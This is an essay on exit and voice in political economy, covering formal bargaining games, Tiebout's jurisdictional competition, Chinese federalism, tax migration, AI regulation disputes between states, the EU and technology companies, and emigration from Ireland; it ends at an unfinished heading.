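Clark and colleagues' third version of the game replaces the abstract benefit with a tax. A citizen's investment earns her Y a year before tax, and the government has just raised the tax rate on it from a low rate, τL, to a high rate, τH. E is now what she could earn in a year, after tax, from the next best use of her money. The government's discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on a dollar it will receive next year, so a government with a δ of 0.9 values that dollar at 90 cents.

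Say a citizen earns $100,000, her tax rate has gone from 20 to 40 percent, and she could keep $70,000 elsewhere. At the new rate she keeps $60,000, so her threat to leave is credible. Moving her money takes a year, so if the government ignores her objection, it collects $40,000 once and nothing afterward. If it goes back to the old rate, it collects $20,000 every year.

An endless yearly payment of τL × Y, starting today, is worth τL × Y ÷ (1 − δ). The government responds if this is at least as much as the single payment of τH × Y. Y cancels out, which leaves the condition in the article:

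δ ≥ 1 − τL/τH

With these rates, a government gives in only if its δ is at least 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.9 values the stream of low taxes at $200,000 and gives in. A ruler who expects a coup next spring might have a δ of 0.4. The stream is then worth about $33,000 to him, so he takes the $40,000 and lets her go. In this version, dependence includes patience, so two rulers with the same economy and the same taxpayers may treat those taxpayers quite differently.

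The condition also implies that a government must be more patient to reverse a larger increase. A government that has raised the rate from 20 to 80 percent gives in only if its δ is at least 0.75. Exit also doesn't protect the investor from every increase. She would accept any rate up to 30 percent, since she would still keep at least the $70,000 she could earn elsewhere. Up to that rate, the government can treat her as it would someone who cannot leave.

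Clark and colleagues then use the tax game to explain democracy. As an economy shifts from farming to manufacturing and services, more people own assets they can move or hide, so rulers have to please more people. They call the outcome a "rich democracy" when a dependent government faces mobile investors, and a "poor dictatorship" when the government is autonomous, because the investors leave. Where investors can't leave, they keep investing, and Clark and colleagues call the outcome a "rich dictatorship".

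These labels overstate what the game shows, because a game with one taxpayer can explain why a ruler spares her but not why he holds elections. Clark and colleagues answer that investors worry about the day when the ruler no longer needs them, so he gives them institutions that will bind him later. They concede that a dependent government may serve only the people who can leave. Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929, for example, looked after industries with advanced technology and skilled people, and preyed on nearly everybody else.

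Some evidence fits the game's predictions. The political scientists John Freeman and Dennis Quinn found that unequal dictatorships were much more likely to become democracies if they were open to international finance. The rich have less to fear from poor voters if they can move their money. Foreign aid is a similar case, with donors in the citizen's role. Clark and colleagues cite research that links aid with democratic reforms after the Cold War but not during it, when donors could hardly threaten to abandon a strategic ally. However, other differences between open and closed economies, and between the Cold War and the years after it, might also explain these results.

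### Voice as bargaining

An earlier paper, *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006), presents a game in which a government can make partial concessions. Citizens and their leaders divide something worth 1, such as control over a policy. Citizens receive a share x, and leaders keep the rest. If the citizens leave, they get qC and the leaders get qL. These add up to less than 1, so both sides can do better if the citizens stay.

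Voice in this game is the capacity to take part in setting policy, and citizens acquire it by organizing, at a cost of w. If they don't organize, the leaders make a final offer that is just good enough to keep them, so x equals qC. If they do, the two sides bargain and split what they gain by avoiding exit, so x equals (1 + qC − qL)/2. Organizing is worth the trouble if the difference between these two shares is greater than its cost:

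w < (1 − qC − qL)/2

The table uses this formula with made-up numbers. Organizing costs 0.15, and the leaders would get 0.2 if everyone left.

| Value of leaving to citizens (qC) | Share if unorganized | Share if organized | Do they organize? | Share the leaders give up | What citizens have after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.45 |
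| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.675 | No | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | No | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A better exit option always helps organized citizens in the bargaining, as the third column shows. But it more quickly improves the offer they would get without organizing, so past some point they stop organizing. This explains both of Hirschman's claims, that the possibility of exit makes voice more effective and that it makes people less likely to use voice.

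Gehlbach also shows that when leaders lose little from people leaving, people don't organize, because they have little to win by bargaining with those leaders. His example is Russia in the 1990s, where workers often quietly accepted months of unpaid wages. These debts were concentrated among employers that dominated the local labor market and had little to fear if workers quit.

Leaders in this game always gain by raising the cost of organizing. Reducing the value of leaving is riskier. With the numbers in the table, leaders who reduce it from 0.55 to 0.40 hope to keep 0.60 for themselves instead of 0.45, but the citizens then organize and the leaders keep only 0.40. Reducing it benefits the leaders if they can also raise the cost of organizing above 0.20, which is roughly what East Germany did with a wall and a secret police force.

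In Clark and colleagues' game, by contrast, the government lost out when it punished voice, because the citizen left. The results differ because Gehlbach's leaders can adjust their offer until it is just good enough to keep people, while Clark and colleagues' government has to return everything or nothing. Real governments are probably somewhere in between, since they can raise wages for doctors in general but can't easily find out what each doctor would accept.

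Gehlbach's game also makes more precise Brian Barry's complaint that Hirschman's loyalty explains too much. Loyalty can work like a tax on exit, lowering qC because people would feel like traitors if they left. They end up worse off even if this drives them to organize. If qC falls from 0.55 to 0.40, for example, they finish with 0.45 instead of 0.55. Loyalty can also work like a subsidy to voice, when people feel a duty to fight for the place. If it reduces the cost of organizing from 0.15 to 0.05, people with a qC of 0.40 finish with 0.55 instead of 0.45. A ruler therefore has good reason to encourage the first kind of loyalty but not the second.

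Gehlbach acknowledges that his game assumes everyone is identical and fully informed. As a result, nobody in it ever leaves, which is a poor fit for East Germany, a case he applies it to, where people did leave. The game also doesn't settle why East Germans protested in 1989, when easier exit should have made organizing less attractive. He suggests that Soviet restraint had made protest seem less dangerous, or that departures had begun to hurt the leaders more. Either change could produce protest in his game, and he had no measurements to show which one did.

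### Exit for people whom nobody hears

Democratic theorists have mostly studied how to give members of a community an effective say, and have tended to treat exit as a matter for markets. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that this overlooks an effective source of power that takes little effort to use, especially for people without a voice. Speaking effectively takes time, education and contacts. A poor parent who can't get a hearing at the school board usually puts up with the school, but she could transfer her child if the state gave her the means. Officials who know that people can leave also have a reason to consult them and to earn a reputation for trustworthiness. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, similarly argues that citizens who can leave a legal order they consider unjustified put pressure on it, sometimes more effectively than they could by deliberating.

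Warren wants governments to organize and pay for such exits, because otherwise only the rich would have them. In terms of the first game, this would raise E for people who now have no credible threat, but it wouldn't raise L. Schoppa objects that no health provider depends much on a single patient, particularly if another takes her place. That is true, but a provider will notice if it loses a thousand patients and the funding attached to them. The Florida schools that improved a little when vouchers were announced faced this kind of loss. Schoppa's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that most towns have only a few schools or hospitals, so vouchers may give people just enough choice to stop them from organizing, without creating enough competition to worry those in charge.

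People can also announce why they are leaving. Montanaro's *Discursive Exit* discusses women who refused to join the Women's March and publicly rejected its claim to speak for all women. Organizers can learn the reasons for this kind of exit, unlike a silent one, but they will respond only if they care that these women stayed away.

### Can having no way out be an advantage?

Schoppa's main argument is against both formal models, which he reads as concluding that voice has no power without exit. He thinks they leave out the most important part of politics, how people come to act together. He also thinks people do this most readily when they cannot leave.

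Schoppa takes one example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Everyone needs water, and nobody can escape the increase by acting alone. Everyone is therefore angry at once and can guess that everyone else is too, so each person has more reason to expect others to join a protest. Schoppa adds that people who rarely move also know their neighbors better and can recruit them more easily.

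The captive citizens in Schoppa's account also show the ruler how much they will tolerate. A cautious dictator might double the price of water, then triple it, and retreat when people begin to hold meetings. Schoppa cites a 2020 study of agricultural societies by Ahmed and Stasavage, who found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to judge how much tax farmers could bear, for example because soil quality varied. A ruler who took the farmers' seed corn would lose next year's taxes, so he had reason to find out how much he could safely take. This is probably the best counterexample to Clark and colleagues' rule, because the ruler depends on the farmers but would lose by ruining them even if they stayed.

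It protects them only up to a point, though. The ruler wants to know how much he can take without damaging the harvest, and may well take exactly that much.

Schoppa's reading fits Clark and colleagues' model better than Gehlbach's. In Gehlbach's bargaining example, citizens get 0.40 if they organize and nothing if they don't, even when leaving is worth nothing to them. This is because Gehlbach assumes that people leave when talks break down, even if they gain nothing by it, and the leaders would lose too much if that happened. In Clark and colleagues' model, the government would not believe such a threat to leave, so it would not give in.

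Gehlbach's numbers include a small version of Schoppa's weak zone. As the value of leaving rises from 0.40 to 0.55, citizens stop organizing and the share that leaders give up falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The citizens are still better off, because they no longer bear the burden of organizing. But the trapped citizens in the first row do worst, so the model supports a dip in the middle without the high point that Schoppa expects when people have no way out. The model would produce that high point only if being trapped made organizing much easier.

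It is unclear how often voice works without the threat of exit. Schoppa drew his curves without estimating them from data, and he asks for experiments to test them. He also assumes that people can speak out with little risk or effort, which was not true in East Germany, where trapped citizens hardly protested for decades. His argument is more plausible for democracies, where an early sign of anger may be enough to worry a politician. Yet a politician worries about angry citizens largely because they might vote for someone else, which Clark and colleagues would count as exit. Part of the dispute is therefore about the definition of exit. If exit includes every loss that people can inflict on a government, then voice needs exit to back it up almost by definition.

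### Violence, norms and coordination

The damage done by a continuing protest is a loss that doesn't fit even that broad definition. Clark and colleagues accept that protest harms the government, but in their game the harm is already done when the government decides how to respond, so giving in doesn't reduce it. A riot or a blockade, however, can continue until the government gives in. Suppose the captive citizen of the third case can do damage worth 1.2 and is willing to keep it up until she gets her benefit back. Ignoring her now leaves the government with 1.3 instead of 2.5, and responding leaves it with 1.5, so it responds even though she can't leave. Burning down the tax office would be hard to call an exit, though a strike might count as one because the workers withdraw their labor.

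The game counts government violence only as part of what citizens lose by speaking, as if a ruler could set that loss as he pleased. In practice he needs people to carry out the violence, so a ruler who is autonomous from the crowd may still depend on his own police. Some of the militiamen in Leipzig did not want to fire on people they knew, and a ruler whose men won't shoot can't punish protest as harshly as he would like.

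Norms also affect the people who speak. Clark and colleagues assume that using voice always lowers a citizen's payoff, and conclude that anyone who uses it must have a credible exit threat. But Hirschman came to think that people sometimes value protest for its own sake. Speaking lowers the captive citizen's payoff by 0.2, so if the satisfaction she gets from speaking is worth more than 0.2 to her, she will speak even though she expects the government to ignore her. In a footnote, Clark and colleagues allow for something similar, where people protest without hope of success to show possible allies that they are willing to accept the loss. Protest is therefore poor evidence that the protesters could leave.

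Both models also treat the citizens as a single person, or as a group that can already act together. This assumption matters most for L. A government may badly need a city's doctors as a group but barely notice when one of them leaves. Each doctor can decide to leave on her own, but a threat from all of them requires each to believe that the others will join in. Lohmann's account of the Leipzig marches is about how people form that belief. Pfaff and Kim's county figures complicate this, because the departures that make a government nervous can also remove the colleagues with whom those who stay would have organized.

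## Does competition between jurisdictions discipline governments?

People with money in the bank can put pressure on a government by sending their money abroad. Unlike doctors who try to alarm a government by leaving, they hardly need to rely on one another, because each can act alone and the ruler feels the combined effect. Eighteenth-century writers hoped this would restrain kings. Economists later extended the idea to residents, and to the mayors and governors who want to keep those residents. They call it jurisdictional competition, meaning rivalry between governments for residents, firms and capital that can move.

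### Wealth that can move or hide

For most of European history, wealth meant land and buildings, which a ruler could count and seize. Trade created more mobile forms, such as cash, company shares and bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay a sum elsewhere. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, quotes Montesquieu's view that these bills had forced rulers to govern more wisely than they intended. The richest traders now had invisible wealth that they could send anywhere, so sudden seizures no longer worked.

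Adam Smith gave two reasons why capital is harder to tax than land. First, anyone can see how much land a man owns, but officials would have to pry into his affairs to learn how much capital he has, so the sovereign may not know how much there is to take. Second, land can't be moved, but an owner of capital who resents the prying can take it to another country, along with the work it paid for, so the sovereign can lose by trying to tax it.

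David Hume complained that holders of the public debt had no connection with the state and could enjoy their income anywhere in the world.

Hirschman thought the eighteenth-century hopes had become less convincing. Capital does flee arbitrary rulers, but it also flees governments that want to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains from growth more evenly. The threat of flight can block a reform, or at least make it more expensive. A finance minister loses the same amount in either case and can't tell from the outflow which kind of policy caused it.

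Small and poor countries are more exposed to this threat. In the biggest economies, Hirschman argued, owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go, so they turn to voice. They try to influence public opinion and policy, and they accept some reforms to show that capitalism can improve. He suggested that this explains why anticapitalist revolutions broke out at the edges of the capitalist world and not at its center. One variable is unlikely to explain so much, and Hirschman conceded that the argument doesn't fit the small, rich welfare states.

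### Tiebout's towns

If a town asks its residents what they would pay for a new park, each has a reason to name a low figure and hope that the others pay. The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that no market could therefore set the right level of spending on public goods. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this need not hold for local government, because people show what they want by choosing where to live. His model makes seven assumptions:

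1. People can move freely and go wherever the mix of services and taxes suits them best.
2. They know how towns differ, and they act on it.
3. They have many towns to choose from.
4. Nobody needs a local job. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. One town's services neither help nor harm the next town.
6. Each mix of services has a best town size, at which it costs least per resident, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
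7. Towns below their best size try to attract people, and towns above it try to shed them.

Tiebout illustrates the sixth assumption with a beach. Suppose a town's 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach to have as much space as they want. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town can't double its population without leaving everyone short of space. People who arrive after the town is full have to find a similar one, and the more such towns there are, the less they have to compromise on what they want.

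He also explains what happens when moving is expensive. If lifeguards everywhere win higher wages, taxes rise in the towns with beaches, and residents who don't care for swimming have to decide whether lower taxes elsewhere are worth the cost of moving. Many will stay and pay for lifeguards they don't want.

In Tiebout's model, each town has a fixed set of taxes and services, and people choose the town that suits them. This could give everyone a suitable town without making any mayor more careful with money. If every town wastes a tenth of its revenue, residents can choose between different services but can't avoid the waste by moving. Tiebout argued in a footnote that competition does impose discipline. He wrote that a city manager whose taxes are high compared with those of similar towns will lose their job, and that this is easy to check because towns' costs are public.

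In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) proved a rigorous version of the theory, but only under assumptions so special that local public goods became essentially private. When he relaxed these assumptions in a series of examples, sometimes no arrangement of people among towns was stable, and sometimes a stable arrangement left people worse off than they could have been. The model therefore does not prove that moving between towns produces efficient local government, though moving may still help.

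Competition between jurisdictions can discipline governments even if not everyone is well informed. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* describes a survey of over 500 households and argues that a minority of informed movers can pressure towns in ways that benefit everyone, as careful shoppers do in ordinary markets. This resembles Hirschman's mix of alert and inert customers. The pressure works best where the informed movers want the same things as other residents. A town that competes for well-paid young couples, for example, may build them a dog park and neglect its bus service.

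### Governments that want as much as they can get

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan treated mobility as a constitutional check on taxation in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed that a government, once in office, raises as much revenue as it can, and that elections restrain it only weakly. A constitution can limit what the government may tax, and it can also divide the power to tax among many governments so that people can leave those that tax too heavily. Brennan and Buchanan distrusted having a central government collect taxes and share them out, because the lower governments then avoid competing, like members of a cartel.

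How much competition between jurisdictions protects a resident depends on the cost of moving. Suppose a town provides each household with services that are worth $5,000 a year and cost the same amount to provide. Moving to an identical town that charges $5,000 would cost a household $12,000, or $1,200 a year over the ten years it would stay there, ignoring interest. The first town can then charge almost $6,200 a year before anyone leaves.

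Homeowners may be in a worse position. If buyers expect the town to overcharge by $1,200 a year forever, and they could earn 4 percent on their money, they will offer about $30,000 less for a house. An owner who sells and leaves bears that loss. The lower price compensates the buyers for the overcharge, so the houses stay occupied and the town has as many taxpayers as before. The economist William Fischel argued in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that American homeowners watch local government so closely because they have most of their wealth in an asset they can't move or insure against bad policy. If he is right, some of the good suburban government that people attribute to exit comes from owners who go to meetings because they can't avoid the loss by moving.

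In *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), Wallace Oates tested Brennan and Buchanan's idea that competition restrains taxation. If it does, government as a whole should be smaller where more of the taxing and spending is local. He found no clear relationship across 43 countries or across the American states. Later studies have had mixed results. Size is an imperfect test, since voters in a well-run town may want to pay for more services.

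### Market-preserving federalism and China

Barry Weingast, a political scientist, asked when federalism limits government. A state strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate what people earn from them, and investors who expect confiscation will invest less. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) credited federalism with solving this problem in eighteenth-century England and in the United States of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and also saw it as a source of China's growth. In *Federalism, Chinese Style*, Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1995) set out five conditions for what they call market-preserving federalism and compared them with Chinese practice.

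| Condition | China in the 1980s and early 1990s |
|---|---|
| Several levels of government, each independent in its own sphere | Largely met after Beijing passed powers down to provinces, cities and counties |
| Lower governments have primary authority over their own economies | Largely met: provinces administered 68 percent of foreign investment in 1992 |
| The center keeps the whole country open as a common market | Poorly met: many provinces put up trade barriers |
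| Governments can't count on bailouts or easy loans | Met for towns and villages, but provinces could press local branches of state banks to lend |
| The center can't take the powers back at will | Partly met: reversal had become costly, but no constitution prevented it |

The second and fourth conditions make local officials lose something when business suffers. Of the 35 provinces and cities with revenue contracts in 1988–93, 19 kept every extra yuan they collected in local revenue. The third condition is needed because a government that can close its borders faces no competition. In 1992, China made about 1.2 million vehicles in more than 126 factories, which were so small that they could survive only because of national tariffs and provincial barriers.

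Something similar happened with pork. Jiangxi province freed the price of pigs in 1985, and farmers began selling them to richer neighbors such as Guangdong. To keep pork cheap in its own cities, the provincial government set up tax offices on the border. County and township governments, which could keep whatever they collected, set up more of them. Farmers then raised far fewer pigs.

China's townships and villages fit the theory best. They could not keep out competitors and had little access to state banks. About three million of their firms went bankrupt or changed hands in 1989, while the state rescued nearly all loss-making state enterprises. Yet township and village firms were making 30 percent of the country's industrial output by the end of 1993. Montinola and colleagues take this as support for their account. It is the most persuasive part of their evidence because it compares firms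 under different constraints within one country.

The wider claim has less support. Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman examined the arguments in *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* and found no convincing link between decentralization and China's success. They proposed that the reforms resulted from a struggle between factions in Beijing. A 1994 tax reform also tested the fifth condition early on. It raised the central government's share of budget revenue from about 22 percent to about 56 percent in a single year, and the economy kept growing fast.

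Chinese officials were competing for promotion as well as investment. Their superiors decided whom to promote, and tax revenue was a visible sign of loyalty and competence. Lü and Landry (2014), in *Show Me the Money*, argue that officials push taxes higher as the number of rivals under the same superior grows, until there are so many that some stop trying. Competition among governments can therefore raise the tax burden on residents if officials' careers depend on somebody else.

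### Foot voting

Ilya Somin, a law professor, makes the fullest case for moving as a form of political choice in *Free to Move* (2020). A single ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. A family choosing where to live gets what it chooses, so it will look into schools, taxes and crime much more carefully. Somin calls this foot voting. He wants more decisions made locally and fewer zoning rules that keep housing scarce, so that more people can vote this way.

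His best example is the Great Migration, in which about six million black Americans left the South between the 1910s and 1970. Most of them couldn't vote there, and many had little schooling, but they learned from relatives and newspapers where conditions were better. Moving helped the migrants a great deal, but it did much less for those who stayed. Some southern employers and officials offered modest improvements to keep their workers, but these did not come close to ending segregation, which lasted until the courts and Congress acted.

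Hirschman objected that some people can vote with their feet more easily than others. He blamed unequal exit, made worse by racial discrimination, for the partial ruin of America's big cities. He suggested, with some irony, that the free-market economist's dream was closer to reality among forest peoples in central Brazil and central Africa. When a Nambikuara chief took too many wives or failed to find food, families joined another band. Such societies never grew into states, and centralized states, which people could not easily leave, eventually overpowered them.

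### What movers and voters respond to

In *Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (2008), Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh tested whether people move toward better surroundings. They divided urban California into small circular neighborhoods of equal size and used a federal register of factories' toxic emissions to see where the air had improved or worsened. They then compared the 1990 and 2000 censuses. Relative to other neighborhoods, those that became cleaner gained population and those that became more polluted lost it. Their model also predicted that large improvements would raise a neighborhood's average income, and the data broadly supported this.

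This is good evidence for the sorting in Tiebout's model. It doesn't test whether any government cleaned the air to attract people, and the rise in incomes suggests that poorer families may not benefit from the improvement.

Research finds that some people move to avoid taxes, though fewer than politicians tend to claim. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Cristobal Young and colleagues found from American tax records that about 2.4 percent of people earning over a million dollars moved to another state in a year, compared with 2.9 percent of the general population. Rich people often have businesses and clients that tie them to a place. People in some professions move more readily. In a 2017 study of the most productive American inventors, Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson estimated that a lasting 1 percent rise in what inventors could keep after tax in one state relative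 to another increased the flow of inventors toward it by about 1.8 percent.

California offers a cleaner test, because in 2012 its voters raised the top income tax rates by up to 3 percentage points. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* (2024) that an extra 0.8 percent of those in the new top bracket left the state the following year. The state lost 45 percent of the expected extra revenue that year, but departures accounted for less than a tenth of the loss. The rest came from people who stayed in California and reported less income. Clark and colleagues would count working less as exit too, and here it mattered far more than moving away.

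Governments can also compete when nobody moves. Say a governor raises taxes by $200 a person. Voters may blame a recession if neighboring states have done the same, but they will suspect waste if only their state has. Besley and Case (1995), in *Incumbent Behavior*, call this yardstick competition and test it on American states from 1960 to 1988. Their 1992 working paper of the same title reports that tax increases hurt governors' chances of reelection, but less when nearby states had also raised taxes. It also reports that neighbors' taxes affected the taxes a state set.

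States might also copy their neighbors' taxes because they fear losing businesses. Term limits help separate the two explanations, since a governor who can't run again has no reason to fear the voters' comparison but still has businesses to lose. In the American data, the governors who could run again were the ones who followed their neighbors, which favors the yardstick explanation. Yardstick competition is also the form that depends least on people being able to move, because voters can compare their state with its neighbors and punish the governor at the next election. It does depend on elections, since without them residents could make the same comparison but couldn't vote the government out.

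### Racing to the bottom, or giving up

Competition between jurisdictions can lead governments to adopt policies that leave their residents worse off. For example, two neighboring states might each have one factory that brings in $15 million in wages and taxes. A pollution rule is worth $10 million a year to each state's residents. If both states have the rule, neither factory moves and each state gains the $10 million. If only one drops the rule, it gives up the $10 million but attracts the other's factory, so it comes out $5 million ahead. The other state loses its factory and ends up $5 million worse off than if it had dropped the rule too. Each state does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both drop it and both lose the $10 million. Economists call this a race to the bottom. It happens even though both governments know what their residents want, because each would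 lose more if its factory left than if it dropped the rule.

Taxes on companies look somewhat like a race to the bottom. The average tax rate on company profits in the countries and territories that the OECD tracks fell from 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent in the early 2020s. But revenue from these taxes did not fall as a share of national income, partly because governments closed exemptions and profits grew.

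Optimists and pessimists about competition for capital agree that it changes what governments do. Cai and Treisman (2005), in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?*, argue that both assume the competitors start out equal. In their model, a region's output depends on its capital k, its government's spending on infrastructure I, and a multiplier A for advantages it can't quickly change, such as its location or its people's education:

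output = A × k^α × I^β

Infrastructure here includes anything costly that makes capital more productive, such as courts and schools. Whatever the government doesn't spend on it goes to public services that don't raise output or to the officials themselves. Even when capital can't move, a government has a reason to invest in infrastructure because it can tax the extra output. Mobility adds another reason, since infrastructure attracts capital, but it may also leave the government with less capital to make more productive.

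The table shows an example with invented numbers. There are many small regions, half rich and half poor, and A is twice as high in the rich ones. Every region starts with 100 units of capital. Both exponents are one third, and governments value a dollar of public spending as much as a dollar in private hands.

| | Capital, if it can't move | Infrastructure spending | Capital, if it can move | Infrastructure spending |
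|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor region | 100 | 11.5 | 22 | 10 |
| Rich region | 100 | 33 | 178 | 80 |

Once capital can move, the rich region more than doubles its investment, while the poor one loses most of its capital and invests less than before. If A were only one and a half times as high in the rich region, the poor region would raise its spending to about 14. So competition disciplines both governments when the regions are fairly evenly matched, but past some gap the weaker government stops trying. Cai and Treisman give the example of Chad, which could build excellent infrastructure and still attract little money away from New York. They also point to African countries that opened their capital markets in the 1980s and 1990s, lost capital and saw no general improvement in government. This fits the model, although those countries had other troubles at the time.

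Capital can also leave suddenly. Blouin, Ghosal and Mukand (2022) find in a theoretical model that the threat of capital flight can improve a government or "overdiscipline" it. Hirschman similarly argued that losing some customers can help a firm improve, but losing too many can make it fail.

### When member states can leave

Residents and capital can leave a jurisdiction, and in a federation the member governments may be able to leave too. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) shows why this option can hurt all of them. Each member of a common market gains from free trade but would like to shelter its own industries. Members can't see exactly who is cheating, so they deter one another by threatening to retaliate when trade seems to suffer. Retaliation hurts everyone, and it sometimes starts by mistake.

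When a round of retaliation begins, a member with a tolerable alternative may leave rather than endure it. To keep that member, the others have to make retaliation milder, which leads to more cheating. Suppose membership is worth 100 in normal times and 60 when a round of retaliation begins. Milder retaliation could raise the 60 to 75 at most, but the additional cheating would reduce the 100 to 85.

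| Value of leaving | What happens | What each member gets in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nobody would leave, so full retaliation deters most cheating | 100 |
| 70 | Members soften retaliation and cheat more | About 90 |
| 80 | No retaliation is mild enough to keep members in, and the union fails | 80 |
| 110 | Members leave and are better off | 110 |

Members do worst in the middle rows, where leaving is attractive enough to weaken the union but still worse than staying in a union that works. In Gehlbach's bargaining game, a better exit option always helped organized citizens because the amount to divide was fixed. In Bednar's game, the amount depends on how willing members are to punish cheats. She concludes that members of a worthwhile union should make leaving as unattractive as they can.

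That advice suits a federation whose members are much alike, as they are in Bednar's model. A region that the others regularly outvote might want to keep the option to leave. But her result also bears on Weingast's third condition, since someone has to stop the provinces from taxing each other's goods. Residents and firms can move freely within a federation partly because its member governments cannot leave at will.

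### Who can leave whom over AI rules?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that this warning made no sense because the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

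Wiener was right about which exit mattered. A company can escape a rule that applies where it does research by moving the laboratory, but it can escape a rule that applies where it sells only by giving up those customers. Few companies would give up California, which has nearly 40 million people and a bigger economy than most countries. A small state that passed the same law would have less leverage. Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that big markets can also raise standards elsewhere, because companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make several versions of a product.

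Companies that can't afford to leave have turned to voice, much as Hirschman expected of capital in the largest economies. In August 2025 investors and executives in the AI industry announced a fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Many in the industry want Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national rule. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

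Supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules burden small developers most and that California's voters would in effect be setting policy for people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Opponents reply that a single rule ends the comparison between states before anyone knows which law works. Weingast's conditions don't settle the dispute, since they require the central government both to protect the common market and to leave lower governments in charge of their own economies. The states can't exit the Union, and the threat over broadband works because they depend on federal money. They can still sue, and their senators can vote as they did in July.

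Technology companies have partly exited the European Union by withholding products. The license for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, withheld the usual rights from people and companies based in the EU. That September, Apple launched live translation through its earphones but withheld it in the EU, blaming a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. European users got the feature a few months later. Withholding one product costs a company much less than leaving a market, and the company can explain its reasons and reverse the decision at any time, so it resembles a strike more than emigration. A threat to leave entirely is less credible. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but he retracted the statement within days.

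These tactics leave European users without the products, and few users will leave the EU to get them. Their governments do seem worried about falling behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, and the postponement has since become law. There were other reasons for the postponement, so it should not be credited mainly to missing products. Dozens of European companies, most of which could not easily leave, had publicly asked for a pause that summer, and the American government was pressing for looser rules. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, which would have been a reason to wait even if every American product had been available in Europe.

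## Does emigration push the home country to improve?

The French economist and statesman Turgot expected emigration to discipline governments, much as people moving between towns were supposed to discipline local governments in Tiebout's theory. He wrote in a 1778 letter, quoted in Hirschman's essay on the state, that America's offer of asylum would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Some 30 million Europeans later settled in the United States, but it is still unclear how much this improved the governments they left.

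Hirschman thought most of those governments were glad to see people go. Emigrants are usually dissatisfied with something, so many of those who left were "actual or potential anarchists and socialists, reformers and revolutionaries". According to this safety-valve argument, the departure of discontented people lowers the pressure on those in charge. Employers could still find workers because Europe's population was growing fast. New immigrants also tend to keep quiet at first, and Hirschman thought the migration had reduced protest on both sides of the Atlantic.

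The opposite prediction is that emigration improves conditions for the people who stay. When laborers leave, those who remain are harder to replace. A laborer whose brother in Minnesota has sent him a prepaid ticket can also credibly threaten to leave, so landlords and employers have a reason to offer better terms before he goes.

Emigrants can also influence their home country from abroad. They send money, which their relatives may spend on food or politics, and they tell people at home how elections, schools and police work elsewhere. These effects can all occur at once, so the number of people who leave isn't enough to predict whether those in charge will feel more pressure or less.

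### Ireland in the 1950s

Ireland changed its economic policy after so many people had left that politicians feared for the country's survival. Its long population decline had stopped after independence in 1922, but in the 1950s about 400,000 people, from a population of fewer than three million, emigrated, mostly to Britain. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 in every thousand left each year. The Irish had long called emigration a safety valve, but by the late 1950s people were comparing the country to a hemophiliac with "blood running out of its veins". Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 the government's plan for national development met no opposition.

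Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s. Hirschman thought the plan had succeeded in attracting foreign capital and spurring industry, but he left open how much it contributed to the fall. Britain's economy was increasingly in trouble and had less room for Irish workers, so some people may have stayed because they had nowhere better to go. The evidence that emigration prompted the plan is stronger than the evidence that the plan reduced emigration, though a stagnant economy would have worried an elected government even without emigration.

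East Germany was losing people around the same time and built a wall. Hirschman compared the two responses to what European countries did in the 1870s, when cheap wheat arrived from America and Russia. France and Germany raised tariffs, while Denmark changed what its farmers produced.

A small country can also try to keep people by offering something that a richer neighbor lacks, such as peace, equality or respect for human rights. Hirschman suggested that people also enjoy knowing their way around a complicated society, and that knowledge is of little use abroad. When he first lived in Colombia, people began their explanations by telling him that it was a very odd country, and they clearly enjoyed saying so. But a government may find it easy to ignore people this attached to their country, just as a school principal may ignore a family that would never leave.

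### Did emigration make it safer to extend the vote?

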